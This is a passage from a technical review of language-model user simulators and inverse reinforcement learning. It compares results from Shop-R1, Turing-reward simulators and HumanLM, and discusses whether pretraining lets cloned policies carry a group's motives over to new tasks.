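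| Training | All actions | Clicks | Searches | End of session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting only | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Supervised | 16.8% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 49.8% |
| Supervised, then paid for exact matches | 16.6% | 8.1% | 3.3% | 45.5% |
| Supervised, then Shop-R1's rewards | 27.7% | 7.4% | 7.5% | 81.8% |

These figures imply that about four-fifths of Shop-R1's large overall gain over supervised training came from predicting the end of sessions. A model with 0.5 billion parameters reached the same 27.7% almost entirely by overpredicting that action. If a shop used that model to simulate customers, far too many of the simulated customers would leave.

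Zhang and colleagues say they want to model how people behave, not to infer their psychological states. Shop-R1 writes a reason before each action, but these reasons are no substitute for an inferred reward function. Another language model made up the reasons in the supervised data, and the later reward for a reason depends only on Shop-R1's confidence in its own wording.

Newer simulators use looser measures of agreement with real users. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a simulator using a second language model, which compares the simulator's message with the real user's and judges which one a human wrote. This judge resembles GAIL's classifier but doesn't learn alongside the policy. The researchers asked 360 people to pick out the real user's message. In chats with AI assistants, people chose the simulator's message 49% of the time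 after supervised training and 57% of the time after training with the judge. On Reddit, the figures were 41% and 50%.

The ideal rate for reproducing people is 50%, although Wang and colleagues treat a higher rate as better. On Reddit, training with the judge brought the simulator to that level. In chats, supervised training had already reached it, and the new messages' rate of 57% suggests that they were closer to people's idea of a typical user than real messages are. Greater general ability doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored little better on human-likeness than an untrained model with 8 billion parameters, because it wrote long, cautious messages like an assistant's.

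*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a method between copying and inferring motives. Its model first predicts a user's beliefs, goals, values, emotions and stance, and a second language model scores how well these fit the user's real reply. Across six datasets of comments, reviews, emails and chats, the method averaged 13.2 out of 100 for matching the content of real replies, compared with 10.4 for ordinary reinforcement learning, 9.5 for the untrained model and 6.5 for supervised fine-tuning. The supervised model had picked up habits such as frequent emojis but missed what people were saying.

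HumanLM's goals and values come from one reply at a time, though. The training rewards the model for describing them correctly, not for finding a single set of values that explains a person's choices in many situations. *MIMESIS* (2026) adds evidence from the reasons users themselves gave for sending a message. These reports could help distinguish motives that can't be told apart from behaviour alone, if people know their reasons and report them accurately.

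Most of these simulators are used to train or test AI assistants, which exposes the simulators to drift. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that as an assistant changes during training, it leads conversations into situations that no recorded user has encountered.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Some researchers do apply IRL to language models, mainly to make better assistants. Sun and van der Schaar describe a method that starts from examples of good replies. A classifier $D$ estimates the probability that a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ came from the demonstrators, and the reward is

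$$r(y \mid x) = \log D(y \mid x) - \log\big(1 - D(y \mid x)\big).$$

If the classifier is as good as possible, this equals the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrators' probability of the reply to the model's. Suppose the group shares an onion 20% of the time and the model shares 50% of the time. The reward is $\ln(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$ for sharing and $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$ for keeping. Apart from a constant, these are the logarithms of the group's action probabilities. As with the log-policy reward earlier, a noisily rational agent with these rewards shares 20% of the time but has learned nothing about why the group shares at that rate.

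The choice between the adversarial method and supervised fine-tuning still affects the result when the model can't match the demonstrators exactly. Sun and van der Schaar explain that the supervised objective favours covering everything the demonstrators do, while the adversarial objective favours their most typical behaviour. Favouring typical behaviour may suit an assistant, but it could leave minorities out of a simulated group.

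*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, argues that IRL generalises better than cloning because it models the demonstrators' reward and can depart from their examples while keeping to their intent. The argument rests partly on the claim that cloning's error grows with the square of the task's length, but Foster and colleagues showed that this growth is not inherent in cloning. Departing from the examples is useful in an assistant, but in a simulator it helps only if the inferred intent is right and the group would depart in the same way.

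Restricting the reward is a more promising route to transfer. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) limits the reward to a small set of named features that a designer chooses and can inspect. *GRACE* (2025) has a language model write the reward as code and revise it until it separates expert behaviour from other behaviour. Its tests covered simulated robots, grid worlds and phone tasks. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses expert answers to train a model to reason, with a second model that learns to distinguish the first model's answers from the experts'.

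None of this work tests whether an inferred reward reproduces a human group's behaviour, and as of late 2026 such tests seem to be rare or absent. The most common form of reward learning, in which many assistants learn from people who choose the better of two replies, doesn't provide this evidence. Sun and van der Schaar count it as a kind of IRL, but it captures what people approve of in a reply, which may differ from how they act. For example, a chef might rate sharing as the better choice and still keep four onions out of five.

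### Does pretraining narrow IRL's advantage?

Oliveira and colleagues had to match onions to money by hand before the reward they learned from the kitchen task could guide donations. A pretrained model's training text describes both as things that people own, need and give away. A policy cloned from written accounts of the kitchen might therefore extend the group's generosity to money without that mapping. If so, IRL would lose one of its main advantages over imitation learning.

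Centaur's result with the magic carpets supports this argument, because a policy that took spaceships as its inputs could not have handled the change of story. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) also supports it, reporting on a model fine-tuned on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies the model had not been trained on, its predictions matched the spread of human responses 26% better than before fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning data included some conditions of a study, the improvement for that study's other conditions was 71%. General concepts therefore help, but records of people doing the same task under varied conditions appear to help much more.

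Having the right concepts doesn't ensure that the model uses them. *General Social Agents* (2025) gives the example of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. Suppose eight people offer 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. A model told to pick random numbers between 6 and 9 predicts these offers well, including any that the designer holds out. It will almost certainly fail in a game where several players pay into a shared pot, even though the model has read about both games. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on the kitchen recordings could learn to leave an onion on the bridge on 16% of trips, or to give when the sacrifice is small and the other person is short of something. Both rules fit the recordings, but only the second also applies to money.

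To address this, the paper prompts the model with general drivers of choice and looks for prompts that also predict behaviour in related games. This is close to IRL if the designer tries many descriptions of what people want and keeps the one that best predicts their choices. The motive is then written as a sentence instead of a formula, and the language model does the planning.

Pretraining also can't reveal a motive that the recordings leave open. In the broken-bridge example, a group that wants the partner to have the onion drops to sharing 27% of the time, while a group that enjoys giving stays at 73%. Suppose pretraining has made the first motive four times as plausible as the second. The best single prediction is then

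$$0.8 \times 27\% + 0.2 \times 73\% \approx 36\%.$$

The model would give this answer for both groups, because their recordings are identical. Pretraining gave the model a prior drawn from other people, which helps when the group resembles them. Suh and colleagues cite evidence that unadjusted models tend to mirror wealthy and educated Americans, so the prior may be worst for the groups that a designer has the least data on.

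IRL can use pretraining too. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits a maximum-entropy reward whose features are a language model's internal representations of each state. The paper uses this reward to infer the values behind the model's own actions, but a designer could fit the same kind of reward to people's choices. If the representations of a partner with an onion and a partner with money are similar enough, the reward would carry over without a hand-made mapping.

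A direct comparison would fine-tune a language model on written versions of the kitchen recordings from both cultural groups, and fit an IRL agent with these richer features to the same games. Both models would then predict how members of each group play keep-or-donate. The recordings already exist, but somebody would have to run the donation game with people.
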